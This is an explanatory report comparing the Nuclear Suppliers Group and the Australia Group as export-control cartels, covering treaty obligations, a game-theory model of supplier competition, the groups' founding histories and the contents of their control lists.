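# The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group compared as export-control cartels

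## What supplier groups are and why exporters need them

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Australia Group are informal arrangements through which exporting states coordinate their controls on goods that could help another country build weapons of mass destruction. The NSG first met in 1975, has 48 members and covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology. The Australia Group dates from 1985 and covers chemical and biological goods. It had 42 countries and the European Union as members when it met in Paris in June 2026, according to its chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). Neither group has a founding treaty or any power to punish. Members, which the groups call participants, agree on lists and guidelines and then write them into national law. Two other supplier groups exist: the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987), for missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement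 (1996), for conventional arms.

### Licences, dual-use items and diversion

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most exports do not need one. When one is required, the exporting firm applies, and licensing officers consult other parts of government before deciding. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) gives examples of what they check for nuclear-related orders: whether the item suits the buyer's declared use, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine procurement, and whether the buyer's country has export controls strong enough to stop the item from being re-exported.

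Such checks matter most for dual-use items, meaning goods, materials, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. Certain valves, pumps and lasers can be used in ordinary factories or in a weapons programme. Chloropicrin, which farmers use to fumigate soil, is also a choking agent. The Australia Group's members called for strict controls on its export at their 2026 meeting.

Licensing officers try to prevent diversion, in which an item sold for a declared peaceful purpose ends up in a weapons programme. Iraq diverted dual-use imports before 1991, while it was a party to the treaty that forbade it nuclear weapons. The NSG's own history, circulated by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the method without naming Iraq. The buyer acquired dual-use items that the group's guidelines did not yet cover and used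 them to build items that were covered.

The groups give their members common lists of controlled items and common practices for refusing exports. The NSG's trigger list covers specifically nuclear items, whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for nuclear material to detect diversion to weapons. A second NSG list covers nuclear-related dual-use items. Australia Group members require licences for 89 chemical precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and for specified pathogens and production equipment. According to the Australia Group's *Activities* page, members refuse an export only when they have a well-founded concern about diversion. Members of both groups exchange information about refusals, but each national government makes its own licensing decisions.

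A licence requirement lets a government block exports of sensitive goods. Brockmann (2019) points out in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* that it also lets the government see where those goods are going, even if it never refuses a licence.

### What the treaties require and leave open

Exporters already had treaty obligations when the groups began work, at least in the nuclear and biological fields. Under Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, a party may supply certain items for peaceful purposes to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material concerned comes under safeguards. The rule covers uranium, thorium and plutonium, as well as equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.

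The treaty's drafters left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen actual or potential supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what the words meant. The papers of this Zangger Committee, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), show that the suppliers also wanted to meet their obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Without a shared interpretation, an exporter that read the treaty strictly would have been at a disadvantage against a laxer one.

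Even when read broadly, Article III.2 does not cover some goods. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered on behalf of the NSG's chair at the treaty's 2026 review conference, names two such categories: technology, such as the design information for a reactor, and dual-use equipment. The treaty therefore covers a gas centrifuge built to enrich uranium, but not a general-purpose machine tool that a workshop could use to make centrifuge parts. The article also requires safeguards only on the nuclear material connected with the sale, not on anything else the buyer does.

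The chemical and biological treaties have broader wording and less detail. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention prohibits. Article VI requires them to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are not used for prohibited purposes, and an annex restricts trade in the chemicals on the convention's schedules. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires parties to prevent transfers that might assist the manufacture of biological weapons. The Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* presents national licensing as a way to carry out these duties. That is fair, but a licensing official cannot tell from these articles whether a fermenter ordered by a vaccine company amounts to assistance. The chemical annex lists chemicals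 but not equipment such as reaction vessels, and the biological convention has no list of agents.

In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The resolution did not include a list of items to control. Exporting states therefore have no common standard for meeting the requirement, and two governments acting in good faith can restrict different items.

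### What a supplier cartel is

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) tries to explain why nine states have nuclear weapons, rather than the twenty-five or more that some analysts once predicted. Much of Gheorghe's explanation concerns the suppliers. She argues that when no cartel regulates transfers, each additional supplier increases competition for market share, and buyers play suppliers off against each other. What the buyers obtain helps them build a bomb or hedge, which means acquiring the ability to build one without doing so.

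In export control, a supplier cartel is a set of exporting states that together hold enough of the supply of a weapons-relevant item that a buyer cannot easily do without them. They must also keep to common terms on whom they supply and under what conditions, so that the buyer gains nothing by going from one to another. A supplier group is a forum with a membership list, and it may amount to a cartel for some items or decades but not others.

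Commercial cartels restrict sales to raise prices and profits, whereas members of a supplier group give up revenue in return for security, so they have no extra profit to share with wavering members. They also stop little trade. Reitmann cites European Commission figures for 2022 under which export controls of all kinds covered 2% of the European Union's exports and stopped 0.04%, though such figures leave out sales that firms never attempted because they expected a refusal. The NSG's members say in the IAEA text that it has no "mechanism for limiting supply" and takes no collective decisions on licences. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of price-fixing, but it does not address the older complaint from excluded states that suppliers set terms that buyers must accept.

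Export controls also differ from sanctions. In a June 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta write that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients to support non-proliferation and security, whereas trade sanctions target one state or end user to change its behaviour. They acknowledge that governments have made this distinction less clear. Even export controls that name no country can affect very few in practice. For example, almost all the licences that NSG members have refused were for states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

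Comparing supplier groups with the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), the Cold War embargo group, causes the most confusion. Western states under American leadership ran COCOM from 1950 to 1994 to keep military and dual-use goods from the Soviet Union and its allies, and disbanded it after the Soviet Union had dissolved. COCOM excluded the Soviet Union as a shared enemy, whereas the NSG included it from the first meetings. The NSG's conditions for nuclear exports also apply even to sales between members. American restrictions on advanced chips for China, which Bromley and Maletta date from 2018, single out one country and in that respect resemble COCOM more than either supplier group.

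In Gheorghe's theory, as Early (2020) summarises it in *Article Review 136*, the distribution of power and the intensity of great-power rivalry shape what suppliers will release. If that is right, even well-drafted guidelines from the groups may hold only while the great powers get along.

### A game with two suppliers

Governments that all dislike proliferation can still contribute to it, as a small game with invented numbers shows. Suppliers A and B each decide whether to sell a sensitive plant to the same buyer. The order earns 10, which they split if both sell. Any sale leads to proliferation, which lowers each supplier's payoff by 8, no matter who made the sale. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

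| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A sells** | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 from selling (10 less 8) and 0 from refusing. If B sells, the harm comes whatever A does, so A gets −3 from selling (5 less 8) and −8 from refusing. Selling is better for A in either case, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs and sells too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ends up with −3 although both would have had 0 if both had refused.

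The severity of the dilemma depends on the size of the order. With two suppliers, the dilemma exists when the revenue R is between H and 2H, where H is the harm (here, between 8 and 16). Above 16, both suppliers would rather both sell than both refuse, so they have no shared interest in restraint. Below 8, the problem is milder. If the order is worth only 6, a lone seller ends at −2, so each supplier will refuse if it trusts the other to refuse too. It will still sell if it expects the other to sell, because −5 is better than −8. In that case, reliable news of each other's refusals could be enough to maintain restraint without punishment. With n suppliers, the dilemma exists when R is between H and nH, so it covers more deals as the number of suppliers grows, in line with Gheorghe's claim about competition.

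Suppliers also meet more than once. If each threatens to sell in every later round once the other breaks ranks, a defector gains 2 now but loses 3 in each round afterwards. Restraint then pays as long as a supplier values the next round at least two-fifths as much as the present one, which is not a demanding threshold. This assumes that each supplier can see what the other has sold.

A third supplier outside the agreement does more damage. If it sells regardless, A and B each suffer the loss of 8 even when both refuse. If they sold too, each would get a third of the order and end at about −4.7. The buyer's ability to get the same item from a supplier outside the group is called foreign availability. In practice, the outsider's product may be worse, slower to arrive or more expensive, in which case the members' refusal still delays the programme.

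The game is too pessimistic in treating every sale as dangerous. If a buyer has a one-in-ten chance of diverting the plant, the expected harm falls from 8 to 0.8, and both suppliers are better off selling. This is a good reason for the groups to work so much on conditions, assurances and end-use checks, which lower the chance of diversion and let the sale go ahead.

By the 1970s, exporters had noticed that competition among them could weaken export controls. The 1970s article *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel* described suppliers undercutting each other's safeguards and political restrictions as they competed for nuclear orders after the 1973 oil crisis. It argued that monopoly had never been an option, even for the United States. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still promoted a "level playing field" among suppliers in its slides at the NPT review conference.

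### Four tests of coordination

Four tests serve to judge how far a group gets its members out of this trap: coverage, agreement, compliance and resistance to evasion.

A supplier group's coverage depends on whether the countries able to supply the controlled goods are members. The number of members is a poor measure of coverage, because one non-member that can make the goods matters more than ten members that export none. China and Russia, for example, belong to the NSG but not to the Australia Group.

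Agreement concerns how deep the common rules go and how fast members can make them. Every change to a control list needs the consent of all members, and Brockmann found that a change can often take two to four years, though the groups sometimes move faster when most members see the urgency. Admitting another supplier improves coverage but gives one more government a veto, which can make agreement harder.

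Compliance means keeping the rules even when that means losing an order, and it is hard to observe from outside. The NSG does not verify how its members apply the guidelines. The Australia Group's *Introduction* acknowledges that the group's effectiveness "depends solely on a shared commitment" and on the strength of national measures. The best test of compliance is how members acted when they had a contract to lose, because years in which nobody wanted to make a doubtful sale prove little.

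A supplier group can fail to resist evasion even if all its members follow its rules. Buyers falsify end-use certificates, work through brokers, route goods through third countries, or buy unlisted parts and make the listed item domestically, as Iraq did.

Success on all four would not guarantee that a weapons programme stops. Brockmann doubts that export controls alone can hold back a determined state with even modest industry. He thinks they can expose its purchases, make them more expensive and give other governments time to try persuasion, sanctions or force. How well suppliers coordinate and how much they slow a programme therefore need separate evidence.

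## How the two groups were founded

Each group began after exporting governments learned that their own countries' goods had gone into a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was a response to India's nuclear programme, which Canada and the United States had supplied, and the Australia Group to Iraq's chemical weapons programme, which companies in several Western countries had supplied. The nuclear suppliers lacked the broad agreement that the Australia Group's founders already had, and they took until 1992 to finish the work they began in 1975.

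### India's test and the gaps in the Zangger Committee

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in a test it called peaceful. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had provided heavy water for India's nuclear work. The reactor came without safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The National Security Archive published the record of that conversation in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of American papers on the NSG's origins.

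In a report of 25 March 1974, about eight weeks before India's nuclear test, a US interagency committee proposed talks with other countries that could supply enrichment and reprocessing technology. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope in uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. These are the two ways to make the explosive material for a bomb. The US officials thought the Zangger Committee could not handle such exports. Its list, like Article III of the NPT, left out technology. France had refused to sign the treaty and did not take part in the committee, so other suppliers might ignore the list if they feared France would sell the same items without safeguards.

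India's test therefore made an already outlined plan more urgent. In early June Kissinger approved consultations with other suppliers on common principles for enrichment exports. Reviving the Zangger Committee was not a serious option. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that its link to the NPT made it unacceptable to France, and that the suppliers might have done better to draft its conclusions without that link. Stewart describes an earlier attempt without the treaty, by a group of Western suppliers that met in the 1960s after India began looking for a power reactor. France insisted on judging its exports case by case, and the group produced no common controls.

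### A small meeting, with Moscow in it

Kissinger decided on 2 August 1974 to go ahead. He and President Nixon had been dismissive of the NPT. He now told his staff that the spread of nuclear weapons was not mainly an American problem, because any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States. He did not want his country "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when others had more at stake.

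Later that month his advisers gave him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a larger, well-publicised conference. He chose the small meeting. According to the National Security Archive, this was probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus. The small meeting left out few important suppliers at the time. The State Department picked the principal nuclear suppliers of the day: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. These seven became the NSG's founders.

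The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but Kissinger's advisers assumed it should be included from the start. It had co-sponsored the NPT with the United States and had kept to non-proliferation norms in its nuclear dealings. The advisers worried more about how Moscow would feel as the only Communist government among American allies, and suggested describing the seven as the "nucleus" of a larger group that could later include Soviet allies. The State Department sent its first message on 17 October 1974, and by mid-December the Soviets had agreed in principle.

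The United States proposed five commitments. Suppliers would sell only under agreements limiting the buyer to peaceful uses, and only with IAEA safeguards on what they sold. They would show special restraint over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing, require physical protection of materials and plants, and consider stringent conditions for unstable regions. The special restraints in this first draft included comprehensive (full-scope) safeguards, which cover all of the buyer's nuclear activities, and this clause was the main point of dispute for the next three years.

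### Why France was pivotal

A State Department paper of 21 December 1974 listed the replies so far. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union would attend. West Germany would come "if all key suppliers" did, which meant France. Japan had not answered, and American officials thought it unlikely to join without France. A French refusal could have kept three of the seven members away, including two that were pursuing sensitive sales. France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany was negotiating a large nuclear deal with Brazil that included a reprocessing plant.

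French diplomats feared seeming to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or being outvoted by the others and made to look like a "renegade". They also had bad memories of COCOM. When President Ford and Kissinger met the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique in December 1974, Giscard complained that one sale of electronics to Poland had taken three years to get through COCOM. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger replied that under his plan the suppliers would agree on safeguards, and each could then sell all the reactors it liked "without further reference to any central authority". He wanted to end competition in safeguards, "especially on the part of the Soviet Union".

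*Revising export control lists*, a 2018 study, treats COCOM as a template for the later supplier groups, but the NSG's founders rejected at least its handling of individual sales. COCOM's members could veto one another's exports, whereas Kissinger promised France that members of the new group would not do so.

France had its own reasons to attend. Kissinger's advisers thought it would not want new nuclear powers to erode its status, or new enrichment plants to undercut its investment in enrichment. It also depended on American highly enriched uranium for part of its nuclear programme. Giscard was more worried about proliferation than the Americans knew. He told Ford that France would stay out of the NPT but follow its rules.

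### The assurances and what they cost

The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, set out his conditions in a letter of 7 April 1975. Kissinger handed his answer to the French ambassador on 18 April, five days before the suppliers were due to meet in London. Its text survives in the State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975), a telegram to the embassy in Paris. Kissinger gave three main assurances:

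- The suppliers would decide by "common agreement", without pressure on any one of them.
- Their meetings would be confidential and informal.
- Their decisions would not, "as a general rule", be retroactive, which protected contracts that France had already signed.

In the letter, Kissinger qualified the promise about existing contracts, though later summaries make it sound absolute. He kept the right to raise "specific situations" that might deserve special treatment, but any decision on them would again need common agreement. He added that Washington did not foresee a formal institution to enforce decisions, and that the other suppliers would not discriminate against France for staying outside the NPT.

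In return, France also asked for looser COCOM rules on selling reactors to the Soviet bloc and for relief from American control over French companies that used American reactor licences. Its third request concerned the uranium left over when the Soviet Union enriched fuel for Western customers, which American policy required the Soviets to send back. In a September 1975 memo, *Instructions to the U.S. Delegations to the Nuclear Suppliers' Conference*, Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that Washington had promised to be sympathetic and that the French saw movement on these points partly as compensation for attending. France hoped to sell the Soviet Union between six and twelve power reactors. The United States, as the leading member, had no cartel profits to share but could offer concessions on other trade, even though this meant loosening controls on exports to the East to help secure tighter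 ones on exports to everyone else.

The seven met in London on 23 April 1975. The American delegation had modest aims. In *Verification Panel Meeting on Non-Proliferation*, Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975) had advised Kissinger to review each country's position without seeking commitments, "so as not to scare anyone away". The suppliers generally agreed on peaceful-use pledges, IAEA safeguards on exported items, physical security, and the same conditions for any re-export. They disagreed over enrichment and reprocessing plants. France would accept multinational ownership of such plants but would not make their sale depend on full-scope safeguards, and West Germany generally took its side. Elliott and Lodal reported in *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference* that the remaining suppliers would not agree to stricter conditions than France did, whatever they thought of the idea. They were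 reluctant because a supplier that adopted a stricter rule alone would have lost orders to France, and the consensus rule had little to do with it.

In June France asked for a meeting of 27 countries. Kissinger's draft reply, discussed in the memo *Draft Letter to Sauvagnargues* (Enders 1975), listed the complications and advised against the meeting. A bigger meeting would have looked less like a cartel, but it would also have given many more governments the chance to object.

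Project safeguards, which covered only the imported item, let a buyer run an uninspected plant beside an inspected one. Canada, whose reactor had helped India, pressed hardest for full-scope safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, Britain counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more that would go along if France did. France, which had itself declined to join the NPT, called the idea "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had not accepted them. Britain had explored a compromise based on "contamination", in which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. French officials argued that a version of this would achieve in practice what Canada wanted. It would have covered many plants, but a buyer could still have run an uninspected programme by keeping its imported and home-made material apart.

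Washington considered forcing the issue. Elliott and Lodal thought the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany, since most of the others would back at least some of the tougher terms. They advised against it because the Americans had little leverage over either country's nuclear exports and had promised the French not to isolate them, and because the talks might collapse. Kissinger initialled his approval of their advice. Canada gave way, although Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau was still complaining to Kissinger in October about the "crass business interests" that wanted to sell regardless. The advice looks sound, since a tougher text without France, and perhaps without West Germany and Japan, would have left the most worrying sales outside any agreement. But the suppliers had settled on the lowest common denominator, as French officials had predicted and George Vest,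 the American in charge of the talks, had accepted.

### What the suppliers agreed in 1975

The suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975. Buyers had to promise not to use imports in any nuclear explosive, and to protect them against theft and sabotage. The trigger list built on the Zangger Committee's but added technology, including the know-how to run a gas centrifuge plant. Every item on the list needed IAEA safeguards, and so did any plant that the buyer copied from imported enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

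The guidelines called only for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants themselves and to encourage multinational participation in them. The Americans had wanted to make supplier involvement in such plants compulsory, but strong opposition reduced this to encouragement. The guidelines applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. This suited Britain, which wanted to keep its own position as a nuclear-weapon state unaffected. The guidelines did not cover dual-use equipment.

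Elliott and Marcum, in *Conclusion of the Nuclear Suppliers Agreement*, told the White House that the text was a set of common policies that each government would adopt for itself, not an international agreement. The text would not have prevented West Germany's deal with Brazil. But they thought the talks had made France and West Germany more sensitive to proliferation. France had reportedly decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology, apparently including the plant for South Korea, and in March 1977 it told Pakistan that it would cancel its sale to that country as well.

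Both arrangements predated the guidelines, and the promise about retroactive decisions did not stop France from changing its mind. It is hard to say how much the London meetings influenced France, because the United States was pressing it separately over the Pakistani plant, and Stewart treats that cancellation as a concession to the Carter administration. Still, France gave up sales that the agreed guidelines allowed.

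### Expansion, publication and fourteen years without a full meeting

The Nuclear Suppliers Group doubled in size in 1976, when Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined. Switzerland accepted an invitation only after ratifying the NPT. The members had considered inviting Australia, which could export uranium, but decided they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. They also discussed including customer countries, possibly India and Pakistan, but left the matter open.

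President Carter took office in January 1977, and his diplomats began to lobby for the full-scope safeguards that Kissinger had dropped. Most members were in favour, but France and West Germany were not, and the French, again afraid of isolation, talked of withdrawing. Meanwhile, press leaks had made the group's secrecy awkward, and developing countries suspected a secret cartel. At their meeting on 20 and 21 September 1977, the members agreed to publish the guidelines. American officials had been reluctant to publicise a text without full-scope safeguards, but they wanted even more to address the suspicion.

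Fifteen governments sent the guidelines to the IAEA with letters dated 11 January 1978, and the agency published them that February. The letters, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), state a shared aim of removing safeguards "from the field of commercial competition", but they also show that the members still differed. Czechoslovakia and Poland said they would supply trigger-list items to non-nuclear states only if they accepted full-scope safeguards. The Soviet Union promised to keep working for a common rule to that effect, and East Germany to keep advocating one. Canada and the United States were on the same side as the Soviet bloc on this question, which divided the NSG more than any other, and the main opponent was an American ally. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they did not yet have the laws to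 carry out the guidelines on technology.

After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991, although West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had all wanted the meetings to continue. French officials told the British that another meeting would revive the complaint that suppliers were ganging up. The Carter administration had also turned its attention to reprocessing and to a new forum, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which it hoped would persuade other countries that reprocessing was unnecessary. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later confirmed to Stewart that the evaluation had in effect postponed the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

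Stewart argues that this break in the NSG's meetings did harm, and his best evidence is Pakistan. As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which supply electricity at the high frequencies that enrichment centrifuges need. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses and were not on the trigger list. In October 1978, British officials decided to put them under export control, and then set about persuading other governments one by one. They started with the five countries known to make the equipment (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), then approached six others that might. By then Pakistan had working centrifuges. Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated controls on such goods if it had kept meeting.

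The lack of NSG meetings may explain why Britain approached governments separately in the 1980s, but it is a less convincing explanation for the first inverters. The NSG was still meeting in 1976 and 1977, and its members had touched on these "grey area" goods without seriously discussing controls on them. Britain also had other reasons to approach governments separately. British officials hesitated to share the matter with Moscow because they feared it might use the information to draw Pakistan closer. Soviet membership had improved the NSG's coverage, but it made the group a less comfortable place to discuss an ongoing intelligence case. British officials also knew that France preferred informal contacts. In 1981, Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead of the NSG, partly because the committee had more members and was linked to a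 treaty.

The NSG's members met again in The Hague in 1991, mainly because of the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. France announced that year that it would join the NPT, and it acceded in August 1992. In the meantime, at a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992, the NSG adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, nearly seventeen years after France had first refused them in London.

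### Iraq's chemical weapons and the Brussels meeting

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. According to the Australia Group's own history, Iraq had bought at least some of the precursors and materials through legitimate trade. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) reports that the chemicals and equipment came from several Western states.

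Several governments responded by separately requiring export licences for certain chemicals. Their controls did not match, and it soon became clear that buyers were trying to get round them. Australia proposed that the countries with controls meet to bring them into line. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. They agreed only that it was worth exploring how to make their existing controls more effective, a much smaller step than the nuclear suppliers had attempted at their first meeting.

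The Australia Group was easier to found than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments that had already imposed controls on their own had shown that they would give up some sales without a promise from anyone else, which put them close to the milder version of the two-supplier game. They mostly lacked a common list and information about what the others were doing. In 1975, by contrast, France and West Germany had large nuclear contracts at stake and doubted that the proposed rule was right at all.

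Even willing governments could not always control companies. In the late 1980s it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Brockmann credits this exposure with significantly strengthening controls on chemical weapons and their precursors. Because Libya had obtained a factory, the affair also showed that controls on chemicals alone would leave a gap. The Australia Group later added manufacturing equipment and technology to its lists. It also took on biological weapons in 1991, after evidence that dual-use materials had gone into biological programmes, and adopted controls on specific biological agents.

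The Australia Group's founding looks smoother than the NSG's partly because the sources differ. Historians can read the nuclear suppliers' private arguments in American and British archives, but the usual account of the Australia Group's first meeting in Brussels is the group's own short official history, which is unlikely to mention a quarrel. The Australia Group's founding probably was smoother, though, because the fifteen countries that met in Brussels already had controls in force.

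### How far the origins explain later differences

Kissinger's letter and its promise of common agreement probably don't explain the NSG's later difficulties. The Australia Group had no France to win over, yet it also takes all its decisions by consensus, and Brockmann judges it the most consistent of the supplier groups at agreeing changes to its control lists. If the same rule goes with different results, how far the members' interests differ must matter more than the rule. Both groups are also informal, so informality doesn't explain the difference either.

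When the NSG was founded in the 1970s, Moscow was an easier partner than Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) dates the strategic rivalries in the group's deliberations to a later period and links them largely to the question of its relationship with India. It also points to changes since the founding, including the loss of American influence, higher hopes for nuclear commerce and a weaker commitment to multilateral diplomacy. Moscow's participation from 1975 meant that a later falling-out would take place inside the group, but it did not cause one.

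The founders' choice of whom to invite has held up better as an explanation. The United States chose the nuclear suppliers for what they could sell, and then had to find terms they would all accept. Australia invited countries that already had controls, so the participants at the Brussels meeting agreed on much from the start and left bringing in other suppliers for later. The Australia Group is still the only one of the four supplier groups without Russia.

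Australia has remained the Australia Group's permanent chair and provides its secretariat, and the group has met regularly since 1985. The NSG had no similar structure in the 1970s. Britain chaired its meetings and wanted a standing arrangement in Vienna through which members could reconvene, but France had said from the outset that it would not accept new institutions. The members went home in September 1977 without an agreed procedure for calling another meeting.

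## What the control lists cover and how items are added

The nuclear suppliers' 1978 guidelines had a single control list. The NSG now keeps two lists and the Australia Group keeps five. Exporters in member countries generally need a licence for anything on these lists, and for other goods only when there is reason to suspect a weapons use.

### Iraq and the second nuclear list

The NSG's original list, the trigger list, covers nuclear material, reactors and their equipment, and plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make heavy water. It also covers some non-nuclear materials for reactors and the technology for all of these. According to the group's history in the IAEA circular, a listed item must be, in the NPT's phrase, "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use.

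For example, the Turkish Ministry of Trade publishes a national list that covers zirconium tubes "specially designed or prepared for use as fuel cladding", the casing around reactor fuel. Under this test, a zirconium pipe made for a chemical works falls outside the entry, even if it looks much the same. The NSG describes the trigger list as illustrative and attaches definitions and notes to help governments interpret it, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much the list covers.

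Because the test depends on purpose, members can also exempt goods from control once they have civilian markets. The Zangger Committee works closely with the NSG on the trigger list. According to its 2026 paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, the committee clarified in 2020 that nuclear-grade graphite not meant for reactors needs no control, and did the same for heavy water and deuterium in November 2025.

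Iraq exploited the same test. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme there, even though the IAEA had been inspecting the country's declared nuclear sites. The dual-use imports that Iraq diverted were general-purpose goods, which are not designed especially for nuclear use. Adding entries to the trigger list would therefore not have closed the gap, and the NSG's members needed a second list with a different test.

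Britain had already run into the problem in 1978, when it tried to stop Pakistan from buying inverters. At the NPT's 1990 review conference, a committee recommended that states coordinate controls on goods that the treaty does not mention but that are useful to weapons programmes, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The NSG attributes its next step to both this recommendation and the evidence from the early 1990s. The timing suggests that Iraq mattered more, since the inverter case had not been enough to make the members resume talks.

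The members adopted guidelines for dual-use exports at Warsaw in April 1992. The accompanying list had some 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. Unlike the trigger list, the dual-use list is definitive, so an item that does not match the technical description is not covered. The entries cover goods for building the weapon and for making its nuclear material. Members word them narrowly, to include only items that are "significant" and "controllable". The second condition excludes goods such as ordinary steel, computers and hand tools, which a weapons workshop also needs but no group of governments could keep from it.

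### The Australia Group's five lists

The Australia Group has separate lists for chemical weapons precursors, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. An equipment entry typically has a name and a technical threshold, and sometimes an exclusion.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers cross-flow filters, which biotechnology companies use to separate cells from liquids. Exporting a filter requires a licence if it has a filtration area of at least one square metre and either can be sterilised in place or uses disposable parts. The entry excludes equipment designed for reverse osmosis, such as desalination units, or for filtering patients' blood, such as dialysis machines.

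Some entries set an upper size limit as well as a lower one. The entry for freeze-dryers covers capacities of at least 10 and less than 1,000 kilograms of ice a day. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels of more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres, and only if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of certain materials, such as glass or titanium. The limits presumably exempt small laboratories and bulk industry. A general statement exempts equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing, provided that its design makes it unsuitable for warfare agents.

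The chemical equipment list also has two notes to stop exporters from hiding controlled goods inside larger sales. Under the first, a controlled component inside an uncontrolled machine is still controlled if it is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. The second covers the sale of a whole plant, at any scale, designed to make a chemical weapon or a listed precursor. Such a rule would have applied to the factory that Western companies helped Libya build at Rabta.

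Entries for organisms and toxins have no minimum quantity. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names each organism and covers isolated live cultures of it, whether natural, modified or synthesised from scratch. To protect medical use, the list exempts vaccines, as well as packaged medical products that contain botulinum neurotoxin and that a state authority has approved for sale. The Australia Group's *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) includes organisms that attack citrus, rice and coffee.

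| Australia Group list | Date of version | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons precursors | 1 October 2025 | 91 chemicals |
| Chemical equipment | 12 March 2026 | 9 types of equipment, plus toxic gas monitors |
| Biological equipment | 1 October 2025 | 11 types of equipment |
| Human and animal pathogens and toxins | 27 March 2026 | 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins, 2 fungi |
| Plant pathogens | 30 November 2022 | 5 bacteria, along with fungi and other crop pathogens |

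Some descriptions of the group give a count of 89 precursors, which dates from 2020, and members have added two since. They also remove entries. In March 2026 they took one off the virus list, leaving number 27 empty.

### How members decide what to list

The Australia Group publishes four factors that its members consider when they add, change or remove an item:

1. whether anyone has used or sought it for chemical or biological weapons;
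2. whether it has significant potential for such use;
3. whether controlling it would hinder weapons programmes;
4. whether the control would be reasonably practical, in economic and administrative terms, to implement and enforce.

Members revised the factors at their annual plenary in June 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). The second factor lets them act before anyone has misused an item. The third concerns foreign availability. The group says the factors are neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Brockmann thinks publishing them gives outsiders some idea of what to expect, but a government could accept all four and still disagree with its partners about how much potential is "significant".

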